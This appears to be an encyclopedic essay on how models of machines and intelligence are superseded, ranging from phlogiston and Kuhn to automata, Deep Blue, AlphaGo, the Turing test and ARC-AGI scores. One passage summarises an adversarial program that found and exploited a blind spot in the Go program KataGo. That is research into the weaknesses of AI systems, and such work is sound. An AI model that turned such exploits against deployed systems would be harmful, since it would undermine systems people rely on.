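# How models of machines and intelligence are superseded

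## What conceptual models are and the ways they are superseded

A conceptual model is a simplified account of what a thing is and how it works, which people use to choose questions, methods and expectations. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers use such models because nobody can hold the whole of a brain or a large computer program in mind. Examples include the brain as a telephone exchange, intelligence as the manipulation of symbols, and an artificial intelligence (AI) as an agent that maximises a goal. A model is superseded when a community stops using it, whether or not anyone has shown it to be false.

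A conceptual model differs from a metaphor, a theory, a definition and a benchmark. Comparing the brain to a telephone exchange is a metaphor when it notes only that messages come in along some wires and go out along others. The comparison becomes a model once somebody takes from it what to look for in a brain (lines, switching points) and what to expect (a cut line silences one kind of message and leaves the rest alone). A theory makes claims precise enough to yield a prediction that could fail, such as how long a signal takes to cross a given length of nerve. A definition settles what a word covers. A psychologist who defines intelligence as skill at learning new tasks has not yet explained how anything learns. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a high score is compatible with many accounts of how a system achieved it. These categories overlap, since most theories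 contain a conceptual model and most benchmarks rest on somebody's definition. In machine learning, "model" on its own usually means a program that has learned from data, rather than an account of what that program is.

### Five outcomes and four questions

"Superseded" covers several quite different fates:

- Refuted: researchers give the model up because its central claim turns out to be false.
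- Restricted: they keep it, for a narrower range of cases than its proponents first claimed.
- Absorbed: they keep it as a component of a later model.
- Bypassed: they move on to other problems, and nobody refutes it.
- Revived: they take it up again after a period of neglect.

Which label fits depends on what the proponents claimed, what problem they built the model for, what changed, and what later researchers kept. The problem is the easiest of these to overlook, and overlooking it makes old models look sillier than they were.

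Phlogiston is a good example. Eighteenth-century chemists supposed that metals and everything that burns contained this substance, and that burning or roasting drove it off. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn recounts in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that chemists of the time wanted to explain why substances have the qualities they have. Phlogiston helped them do this fairly well. They could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do by treating each metal as a different earth combined with the same phlogiston. They could also explain why burning sulphur or carbon produces acids, and why the volume of air shrinks when something burns in a closed vessel.

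The chemistry of gases then advanced quickly. Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, differs consistently from ordinary air, and his successors found so many distinct gases that they could no longer apply the phlogiston theory consistently. Kuhn estimates that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. The theory also held that metals lose phlogiston when roasted, yet some metals get heavier. At least a few Islamic chemists had known this centuries earlier, but hardly anyone saw it as a problem until the balance was a standard tool and Newton's theory of gravity had led chemists to treat weight as the measure of how much matter is there. Even then, the theory's defenders suggested that phlogiston might have negative weight, or that particles of fire might enter the metal as phlogiston left.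 In Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, a burning body instead takes something from the air.

Phlogiston theory's central claim was false, so "refuted" is the right label, though no single experiment refuted it. But the label leaves out part of what happened. Chemists who believed in phlogiston developed the techniques for telling gases apart, and one of them, Carl Wilhelm Scheele, first produced oxygen in experiments designed to take phlogiston out of heat. Chemists kept those techniques but lost the theory's explanation of why metals are alike, which Lavoisier's chemistry did not replace. Kuhn notes that during much of the nineteenth century, chemists no longer counted it against a theory that it could not explain the qualities of compounds. The question was thus bypassed, then revived when quantum mechanics let chemists return to it with great success.

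Newtonian mechanics is the standard example of restriction. Engineers still use it daily, and physicists can say where it works. They can derive equations with the form of Newton's from the laws of relativity by adding the condition that (v/c)² ≪ 1, where v is the relative speed of the bodies and c is the speed of light. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so (v/c)² is about one part in a hundred million, and the error from using Newton's equations is correspondingly small.

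Kuhn disputed this picture on two grounds. First, the symbol for mass in the derived equations still refers to Einstein's mass, which is convertible with energy, while Newton's mass is conserved, so the equations look like Newton's laws but are not the same laws. Second, any theory, even phlogiston theory, becomes unassailable if it is limited to the phenomena it handled well.

The second argument seems right as far as it goes, since "restricted" is a useless word if it only means "correct where it was correct". But Newtonian mechanics differs from phlogiston theory because its successor lets anyone state in advance where the old equations hold and roughly how far off they will be, even in cases nobody has measured. Kuhn himself granted that the derivation explains why Newton's laws ever seemed to work. The argument about meaning is best taken as supporting a separate verdict on Newton's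 view that space and time are absolute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* says that Einstein's analysis of simultaneity showed this view to be incorrect, so it was refuted, while the equations were only restricted.

The remaining outcomes occurred in the same history. Newton absorbed the rules of collision that Christiaan Huygens, Christopher Wren and John Wallis had worked out while treating nature as particles that act only by contact. Physicists then bypassed the search for a mechanical cause of gravity. By the middle of the eighteenth century, nearly all of them accepted attraction as innate, though nobody had proved that there was no underlying mechanism. Leibniz's complaint that absolute space serves no purpose in the theory died out in the early decades of the eighteenth century, but physicists revived it at the end of the nineteenth, when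 it became relevant to experiments with light. It therefore makes little sense to ask for a single verdict on a whole model.

### Paradigms, crises and protected cores

Kuhn's general account of such changes rests on paradigms, which his preface describes as recognised scientific achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions" to a community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a community shares, including theories, instruments, values and even metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a particular solved problem that researchers copy, such as Ptolemy's computation of planetary positions.

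Once a field has a paradigm, its researchers do what Kuhn called normal science. They use the paradigm's tools to solve the puzzles it raises, and they do not test the paradigm itself. An anomaly is a result that does not fit the paradigm. Researchers shelve most anomalies or explain them away, and Kuhn thought this was healthy, because people who dropped a framework at every setback would never push it far enough to learn where it fails. When anomalies accumulate in important areas, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. Rival versions of the theory multiply, as they did with phlogiston. Before Copernicus, astronomers could always fix a given discrepancy by adjusting Ptolemy's system of circles, but the system's complexity was growing much faster than its accuracy, and a correction in one place tended to produce an error in another.

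A revolution follows if the community adopts a rival paradigm. Kuhn's most contested claim was that no neutral rule settles this choice. The two paradigms leave different problems unsolved, and their supporters disagree about which problems count. Adopting the new paradigm can even leave science with fewer explanations in some area than it had before. Philosophers call this "Kuhn-loss", and a textbook example is the loss of an explanation for why metals resemble one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some qualitative explanation. Many of his early critics therefore went too far when they took his account to mean that science is irrational.

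The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a firmer way to compare rivals. His unit of comparison is the research programme, a series of theories that share a core which their adherents protect from refutation. Around the core are auxiliary assumptions, which the adherents may change. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, use Newton's programme as an example. Its core is the three laws of motion, and its auxiliaries include procedures for measuring mass and velocity and conventions about acceptable error. When a prediction fails, scientists revise the auxiliaries. The programme progresses only if these revisions lead to new predictions and observation confirms some of them. It degenerates if scientists only patch it after each failure. PhilPapers' *research programs* describes the choice between programmes as a comparison of their progress in this sense.

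The two best-known patches to Newton's programme show the use and weakness of Lakatos's test. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to the calculated position. Some astronomers also proposed an unseen planet to explain deviations in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and general relativity eventually accounted for the orbit. The two patches seemed equally reasonable when astronomers proposed them. Lakatos's test can distinguish them only after the results are known, so it is of limited use for judging a programme that is still running.

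### Where the two accounts fit AI badly

Several writers have applied Kuhn to AI. The most systematic attempt, *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023), describes four paradigms, each with an exemplar and a bottleneck or unsolved problem that holds it back.

| Paradigm | Exemplar | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | If–then rules that people write down | Extracting knowledge from experts; handling uncertainty; errors of common sense |
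| Machine learning | Relationships learned from labelled examples | People had to turn raw data into suitable features by hand |
| Deep learning | Networks with many layers that learn features from raw images, sound and text | Nobody can easily interpret what a network has learned |
| General intelligence | The same kind of network, pre-trained on broad data and reused across tasks | Opaque, sometimes false or unpredictable output, hence a problem of trust |

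The table is a useful summary of what stalled progress and what restarted it, but it applies Kuhn more loosely than it appears to. Most of the bottlenecks are practical limits. Interviewing doctors for years to write down their rules is slow and expensive, but that doesn't contradict a claim about the world, the way the weight of roasted metal did. The errors of common sense come closer to a real anomaly. The last two rows also share an exemplar, as Dhar acknowledges, so the final step extends a paradigm, in Kuhn's narrow sense, rather than replacing one. The periods also overlap, since researchers were already building neural networks in the 1950s. Kuhn's scheme does fit what was lost in the move from expert systems to neural networks. An expert system holds its knowledge in separate rules that a person can read, while a neural network spreads the same knowledge across a great many numerical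 connections, so researchers gained performance but gave up an explanation they used to have.

The deeper difficulty is that AI researchers build the things they study. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, called AI a science of the artificial for this reason. A programmer whose system fails can change the system or the task, whereas an astronomer cannot change the planets to fit Ptolemy's model. Partridge and Wilks raised this doubt, among others, in a 1986 report, *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, which Partridge (1990) republished under the same title as a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume. They found a crisis in AI, but disconfirming instances had not caused it, and they took that as strong evidence that AI is engineering. The pressure came from software engineers, who expected a programmer to specify a problem completely before writing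 code and, ideally, to prove that the code meets the specification.

Partridge and Wilks argued that this standard cannot apply to a task like understanding language. Ordinary speakers will produce meaningful sentences outside any set that has been written down, so no complete specification exists for a program to satisfy. AI programmers had always worked instead by running the program, understanding what went wrong, debugging it and editing it. The goal is adequacy. A program's interpretation of a sentence in its context can be more or less adequate, and there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct. In *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, from the same Cambridge volume, Partridge summarises two contributors who go further in this direction. Needham compares AI with chemical engineering, finds no real difference, and recommends that people stop worrying about foundations.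 Sparck Jones likewise thinks that AI programs make most sense as engineering.

This argument holds for programs but only partly for conceptual models. A claim such as "human language follows a finite set of rules that linguists can write down" is about something nobody built, and it can simply be false. A claim such as "the best way to build a translator is to write down the rules" recommends a method, which can only do worse than another method. The two kinds of claim often appear together in AI, and people easily mistake evidence against one for evidence against the other.

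Kuhn thought that two paradigms rarely coexist peacefully in a mature science. His account fits AI poorly here too, because rival paradigms routinely coexist in AI, though not always peacefully. Partridge and Wilks listed six standards of acceptable work that were current at once, from "only proved programs will do" down to "a working demonstration will do", and observed that the adherents of each rejected everything below it. Several of the rival approaches in AI have solved problems and had paying users, which makes it hard to explain their coexistence by saying that AI was then an immature science of the kind Kuhn called pre-paradigm, where schools argue over fundamentals and lack an agreed body of success to build on.

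Dotan and Milli use the term "model-types" for families of learning program, such as deep learning, decision trees, graphical models (which represent probabilities as a network of linked variables) and support vector machines (which separate classes by finding the widest gap between them). A researcher commits to a model-type much as a physicist commits to a paradigm, and the commitment guides which problems she picks and which solutions she tries. When results disappoint, she adjusts the settings or blames a shortage of data, which looks a lot like revising Lakatos's auxiliary hypotheses. But a model-type is not itself a hypothesis. A support vector machine, for example, makes no claim that could turn out false, so it has no core to refute.

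One type of model replaces another mainly because it performs better. The usual example is the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate in the two previous years had been 25.8 per cent. The only deep learning entry in 2012 had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten points better than the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

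Dotan and Milli think that this result is weaker evidence than people take it to be. A team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had won four computer vision contests with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, and the field had barely reacted. ImageNet differed in size, with 1,461,406 images, while the older PASCAL VOC contest had 19,737 images in 20 classes in 2010. Some model-types do better than others when data is scarce and worse when it is plentiful, and deep learning needs plenty of both data and computing power. Treating ImageNet as the decisive test therefore meant choosing to measure progress where both are abundant, and this way of measuring progress gained acceptance together with deep learning.

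That choice also favours some values over others. Expensive processors concentrate the ability to do research in rich companies. Large data sets of personal information reduce privacy. Training consumes energy, and one study they cite found that a single large model produced more than three times the carbon emissions of a car over its lifetime. Ranking programs by accuracy alone gives little weight to being able to see why a program decided as it did. A hospital that must justify each decision could reasonably prefer a less accurate program that its doctors can inspect.

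This argument shows that the claim "deep learning is better" is incomplete until someone specifies the task and the resources. It does not show that the result was arbitrary. Given those photographs and that amount of computing power, the error fell by ten points, and supporters of other model-types could see that too. Dotan and Milli concede the main point, because the disagreement they describe is about which measure to use. Kuhn's stronger claims require the two sides to mean different things by their words or live in different worlds, but this disagreement does not. People who disagree only about a measure can at least say what they disagree about. To judge any particular case in AI, we therefore first need to find out which measure each side was using.

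### From cybernetics to language models

In the 1940s cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, treated both as systems that use feedback to correct themselves. The name "artificial intelligence" dates from the mid-1950s, and much of the early work under it consisted of programs that searched through possible moves in games. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, were dominant from the late 1960s to the late 1980s in Dhar's chronology, until their difficulties became too plain to ignore. Other researchers had meanwhile been working on neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit computes a number from the numbers it receives and passes it on. The connection strengths make up most of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Training adjusts them,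 usually in many small steps, to reduce the network's error on examples. Learning from data spread through the field in the late 1980s and 1990s, and after 2012 neural networks with many layers became its dominant tool. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Nearly all language models today are neural networks with billions of parameters or more, and most descend from the Transformer, a 2017 design that estimates how each part of a passage depends on the others. Reinforcement learning, an older method, adjusts a system according to rewards for what it does and needs no worked examples of the right answer. Developers used it to make the replies of ChatGPT, a conversational program released in 2022, more acceptable to people, and they have since used it to train language models to carry out long tasks with software tools.

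## How the line between mechanism and intelligence has moved

Each approach to AI came with a view of what machinery can do and what takes a mind, and people have tended to revise both parts together. In *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life*, the historian Jessica Riskin (2003) traces this pattern to the eighteenth century. She argues that the builders of automata (machines that imitate living things) were testing how much of life and intelligence they could reproduce mechanically. When they succeeded, people might think more of machinery or less of the ability it had reproduced. People have long compared the brain with the latest machine, but in Riskin's account, ideas about intelligence also shaped what people thought a machine could be.

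### Automata, genuine and fake

Jacques de Vaucanson began exhibiting automata in Paris in 1738. One played a real flute. It had bellows for lungs, and its lips, tongue and fingers moved. Riskin treats such machines as research as well as showmanship, and Vaucanson's work on a companion figure that played a pipe supports her view. While building it, he found that the air pressure a note needs depends on the note before it.

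Vaucanson's duck swallowed grain and, after a pause, excreted. He claimed that it dissolved its food as a live duck does, but in the 1780s an observer worked out that the grain stopped at the bottom of the mouth tube and that somebody must have loaded the droppings into the tail before each show. The wings, however, closely copied a real duck's anatomy. Someone arguing that an animal is just a mechanism could therefore cite the wings, while a skeptic could cite the faked digestion.

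Vaucanson went on to inspect silk manufacture for the French government, and in the 1740s he built an automatic loom. According to a report at the time, an ox or an ass could drive it and make finer cloth than the best silk workers. This was praise for the loom, but it also belittled weaving by suggesting that an animal could do it.

Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court, built a fraudulent chess-playing machine and a genuine speaking machine. The speaking machine, which he described in a book of 1791, had bellows, a reed in place of the vocal cords and a flexible mouth that the operator shaped by hand. It could produce words and short phrases. Around 1830 the English scientist Robert Willis showed that vowel sounds could be made without imitating a mouth, using a reed and a tube of adjustable length.

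Kempelen's other machine was the Turk, a life-sized figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet and played strong chess. He first showed it in 1770, and it toured for decades. A human player hid inside the cabinet, concealed by machinery that did very little.

### Poe's argument and the governor

In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe set out to prove that the Turk, by then owned by the showman Johann Maelzel, could not be a "pure machine". He compared it with the calculating machine that the English mathematician Charles Babbage was designing. Poe accepted all the powers claimed for Babbage's machine, including the power to correct its own errors, because calculation is "fixed and determinate". He argued that each step of a sum follows necessarily from the data and the steps before it, so a mechanism can reach the answer unaided. In chess, no move necessarily follows from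 the one before, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on. Even if the Turk's own moves were determinate, Poe added, the will of its opponent would keep interrupting them. He concluded that a mind had to be directing it.

Poe's conclusion was true, but his argument fails because he confused the course of a game with the rule by which a player chooses moves. The laws of chess don't determine White's first move, but a player can still have one fixed reply to every possible position. A machine with such a rule would be determinate at every step, but its games would remain unpredictable because the opponent's moves would be new data.

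Machines that worked like this were already common. In 1788 James Watt fitted his steam engine with a governor, a pair of weights that spin with the shaft. When the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outwards and close the steam valve. When it slows, they drop and open the valve again. The builder could not predict what load the engine would meet during the day and did not need to, because the design fixed only how the governor responded to changes in speed. Furnaces that regulated their own temperature were older still.

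Poe's failure to consider governors is understandable. A governor holds one quantity steady through a direct linkage, and nothing about it looks like a decision. Engineers had no general account of feedback that covered both steering toward a goal and keeping an engine at speed until cybernetics supplied one in the 1940s. A governor also provides no design for a chess machine, which must register a whole board and compare possible continuations. So although governors prove Poe's principle false, a machine that could really play chess, as the Turk appeared to, may still have been impossible to build in 1836.

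Babbage came much closer to the right answer. According to the Library of America (2018), his 1864 autobiography reaffirmed his belief that game-playing machinery was bound to come, and his journals contain schemes for a machine to play tic-tac-toe. The autobiography reduces play to a list of questions about the position on the board. The first is whether the automaton can win with its next move. If it can, it should make that move. If not, the next questions are whether the opponent could win next and whether the automaton can prevent it. Later questions concern moves further ahead. Poe had left out this kind of fixed response to a varying position.

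Poe's essay in the Southern Literary Messenger also lists observations about the Turk, one of which has aged worse than his main argument. The Turk sometimes lost, and Poe thought that a pure machine "would always win", since a principle that could win one game could be extended to win them all. He underestimated how difficult that extension would be. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so there are more than 10 to the power of 120 possible lines over 40 moves a side. Most experts also suspect that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, no machine could win every game. Poe reasoned better from the Turk's behavior. It rolled its eyes and shook its head when the next move was obvious, and kept still when the position was hard. A designer would have arranged the opposite, but a man hidden in the cabinet would be too busy thinking about a hard position to work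 the head.

In the terms used for phlogiston and Newton's mechanics, later machines refuted Poe's claim that only determinate processes can be mechanised, at least as he meant it. His description of how a calculating machine works internally survived, since an ordinary chess program still computes each step from the data it has.

### How calculation lost its standing

Poe could treat arithmetic as mechanical without arguing the point, but people had not always seen it that way. The historian Lorraine Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes how calculation fell from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970, and most of that fall had little to do with clever machines.

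The line between mechanism and intelligence began to move with a way of organising people. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony took on the job of computing some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, and he decided to produce them the way a factory makes pins. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into sequences of additions and subtractions. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did about a thousand of these a day with only quill pens, working in duplicate to expose errors. Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors often came from the workers with the least intelligence, and said these people had "an automatic existence, so to speak".

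Babbage inferred that if mindless workers could calculate reliably, mindless machines could too. But calculation was still far from losing its status as intellectual work. In the 1820s, an admirer of Babbage's Difference Engine praised it for putting "mechanical performance" in place of "an intellectual process". Reliable machines were also slow to arrive. Thomas de Colmar invented his Arithmometer in 1820, but only 500 were sold between 1821 and 1865. About 18,000 were in use by 1910.

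Once calculating machines were common, psychologists changed their minds about people who were good at arithmetic. Biographers had treated the early feats of calculation by Euler, Gauss and Ampère as signs of mathematical genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, experts insisted that great mathematicians were rarely lightning calculators and lightning calculators even more rarely great mathematicians. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies and set one of them against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on longer problems. Binet concluded that prodigies were remarkable for their memory and attention.

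Daston's conclusion is narrower than Riskin's. In her view, calculating machines made human calculators look mechanical, but did not make machinery look intelligent or prepare people for the idea of AI. Riskin describes influence running both ways, but here it ran in only one direction for well over a century.

Demoting calculation to mechanical work was only partly justified. Binet's results and the careers of mathematicians are real evidence that skill at sums is separate from mathematical insight, and this could be discovered without machines. But "mechanical" also wrongly suggested "effortless". Operators had to concentrate so hard that an efficiency-minded French railway accountant thought he could ask them for at most six and a half hours of card punching a day, for only fourteen days in a row. Psychologists at the time regarded this kind of sustained voluntary attention as the highest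 expression of consciousness. Machines also made the work harder to plan. At Britain's Nautical Almanac office, one man used to be told to "do the Moon Transit" and would hand over the result months later. With machines, six or seven people did the same job from 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions, which the superintendent had to write. Some of the intelligence had moved from the people calculating to the person who organised them. Employers also gave the machine work to women, whom they paid less, and this probably lowered its prestige.

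### The AI effect

After computers arrived, people started to complain about this pattern, which came to be called the "AI effect": the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described it in her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. AI researchers usually bring it up to accuse critics of calling a task impossible and then, once researchers achieve it, saying it never counted.

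Whether the accusation is fair depends on three statements that cannot all be true:

1. Doing this task takes intelligence.
2. This machine does the task.
3. This machine is not intelligent.

Someone who believed the first and third claims has to give something up when the machine succeeds. Giving up the third means calling the machine intelligent. Researchers who complain about the AI effect think that, to be consistent, one must do this, but there are other ways to resolve the contradiction.

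Another response is to deny that the machine really did the task. This was right for the Turk, and it is right for a program that has memorised the answers to an exam. The philosopher John Searle made a more ambitious version of this argument in 1980. *Thinking Machines*, an article in Distillations magazine, describes his thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, looks up each Chinese message in a book and copies out the reply it gives. The people outside think they are having a conversation, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that conversing does not by itself mean a program understands anything. It would be unfair to accuse him of evasion, since he argued this long before any program could converse well, but his argument does not allow any performance, however good, to count as evidence against it.

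Most of the argument is about giving up the first statement, in which "takes" could mean two things. It could mean that people who do the task well tend to be intelligent, or that the task can't be done without intelligence. Only the second meaning creates a contradiction. Even if chess skill went with planning and foresight in every human player, a machine could still play well by another method. Binet's contemporaries made a similar discovery about arithmetic when they stopped treating skill at calculation, which accompanied intelligence in Gauss, as intelligence itself.

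So a critic who drops the first statement may have learned something, or he may just be protecting the third. He is evading if his only reason is that a machine has succeeded, but he has a real reason if he can describe how the machine did it and show that its method leaves out what people valued in the human performance. His case is stronger if he said beforehand what would change his mind. Some critics never held the first statement. Distillations contrasts the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 described intelligence as a general capacity, with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in 2009 defined it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". On Spearman's view, a program with a single skill would not count as intelligent, however good it became.

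### Chess and Go

Chess is the clearest case because people stated their views in print. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might well get bored with chess.

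On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won the last game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Distillations, it could analyse 200 million moves a second and rated positions with the help of a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin. At that speed it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. With 35 moves to choose from at each turn, that would be enough to search every line of play only about seven moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. Deep Blue searched further by skipping lines that a competent opponent would never allow and by following forcing sequences beyond the usual depth. It then picked the move that led to the best-rated outcome. It could only play chess and could not explain the rules.

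This satisfies the test for an honest revision, because everybody could see how the machine worked, and its method left out nearly everything that had made chess look like the core of intellect. Hofstadter had given up a definite prediction the year before, because Deep Blue's win in a single game against Kasparov was evidence against it. He said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not.

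The same match also shows the risk of inferring intelligence from moves. In the first game, Deep Blue made a strange sacrifice. Kasparov could explain it only as human interference or something like creativity, and the thought unsettled him for the rest of the match. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, revealed much later that because of a bug, the program had failed to settle on a best move and had played a random one.

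Critics who said that computers had won at chess only through speed could point to Go. A Go position offers around 250 moves, and nobody had found a simple formula for judging who was ahead, so searching as Deep Blue did was hopeless. Strong players talked about shape and intuition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its neural networks had learned which moves to consider and who was likely to win, first from about 30 million positions in human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. In 2017 a successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi given only their rules. It beat the leading conventional chess program while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with that program's 60 million.

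"It's just brute force" was therefore a fair description of Deep Blue but a poor one of AlphaZero. Anyone who still said it after 2017 was showing the AI effect in the bad sense. A better reason for caution came in 2022, when researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. Human beginners can see when a ring of stones is in trouble, so KataGo had evidently become superhuman without learning a concept that people consider basic. This means that winning at Go needs less understanding than it seemed to, even though the program uses something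 a lot like intuition.

### The Turing test

Because games are narrow, a critic can always say that a machine has only found a trick for one game. Alan Turing designed his 1950 test to answer this objection by letting an interrogator ask about anything. She exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

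Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this three-way version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Nearly 300 people, some undergraduates and the rest recruited online, took part in just over a thousand rounds. In each round, an interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. A program that nobody could tell from a human would be judged the person half the time.

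| Program | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a given character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play a given character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The character was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA is a 1960s program that spots keywords and turns the user's statements into questions.

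GPT-4.5 more than passed the Turing test, as interrogators picked it over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four. The same interrogators recognised ELIZA as a machine 77 per cent of the time, so carelessness does not explain the result. Anyone who had defined machine intelligence by the Turing test, and who dropped that definition in 2025 without explanation, was changing the standard after a machine had met it.

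In the table, the instructions alone raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent, presumably without making the model more intelligent. They told it what kind of person to imitate, so a large part of the score reflects style. Interrogators also had only five minutes of typing, which many spent on small talk. Jones and Bergen say that the test measures whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which matters a good deal for fraud and companionship but is different from intelligence. The result seems to limit the Turing test's scope rather than refute the test. A longer test with expert interrogators, who know where these programs go wrong, would be much harder to pass and closer to what Turing had in mind.

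### The ARC-AGI series

Chess, Go and conversation each served as a working definition of intelligence, and a system could meet each one by being very good at a particular skill. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong measure, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much practice it gets. His test is called ARC-AGI, where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of abilities that people have. It consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

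In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder second version in 2025 and a third, ARC-AGI-3, in 2026. The third replaces the static puzzles with unfamiliar games, which a system has to explore to work out the rules and the goal without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

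*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, gives two scores for the model. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model carries from step to step | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning, with older conversation compressed |
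| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, which is directly relevant to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness for Astra's high score. The best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at full effort. TNW also points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol scored 7.8.

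That is still an eightfold gain, and the title is an overstatement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described the effect of letting its older model retain its reasoning and compress long conversations. Three times 7.8 is about 23, so those settings cannot explain a score near 100 unless the model has also improved. The adapter may also be the fairer test, because a human player does not lose her train of thought after each move and have to rebuild it from notes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it is the same for every model.

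In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls Astra the best model the foundation has tested and a "meaningful step change". But the foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Chollet explained why in 2024, when o3 did well on the first version of the test. Passing one of these tests shows that a system can adapt to the kind of novelty the test contains, but the system may still fail at things people find easy, as o3 did. His criterion for general intelligence is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

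I don't think this is the AI effect turned into a policy, or at least not yet, though critics could say that a new test will be ready whenever a machine passes the old one. Chollet announced the rule before the high scores came in, and it could go against him, since test designers might run out of such tasks. One weakness of the rule is that failing to find a task never quite proves that none exists. How a machine passes the test also matters, as it did in chess. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, using a shorthand it devised itself. This is much closer to what people hoped the test would require than Deep Blue's search was to what they admired in grandmasters. It is still unclear whether Astra would do as well on problems that look nothing like small games, since any laboratory can train its models on similar games.

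### Two verdicts on the same systems

Some researchers think the argument should already be over. In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their evidence includes the Turing-test result and the models' competence across mathematics, science, languages and programming. They mainly argue that critics ask machines for perfection, mastery of every field, or a mind that works like ours, though no one asks this of a person before calling her intelligent.

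Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They compared models with the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten areas drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 did well on general knowledge and mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are weak evidence about Astra, but the objection about memory may still hold. The researchers argue that developers hide this weakness by letting models keep an enormous amount of text in view at once. They would probably say something similar about an adapter that preserves a model's reasoning and compresses its history.

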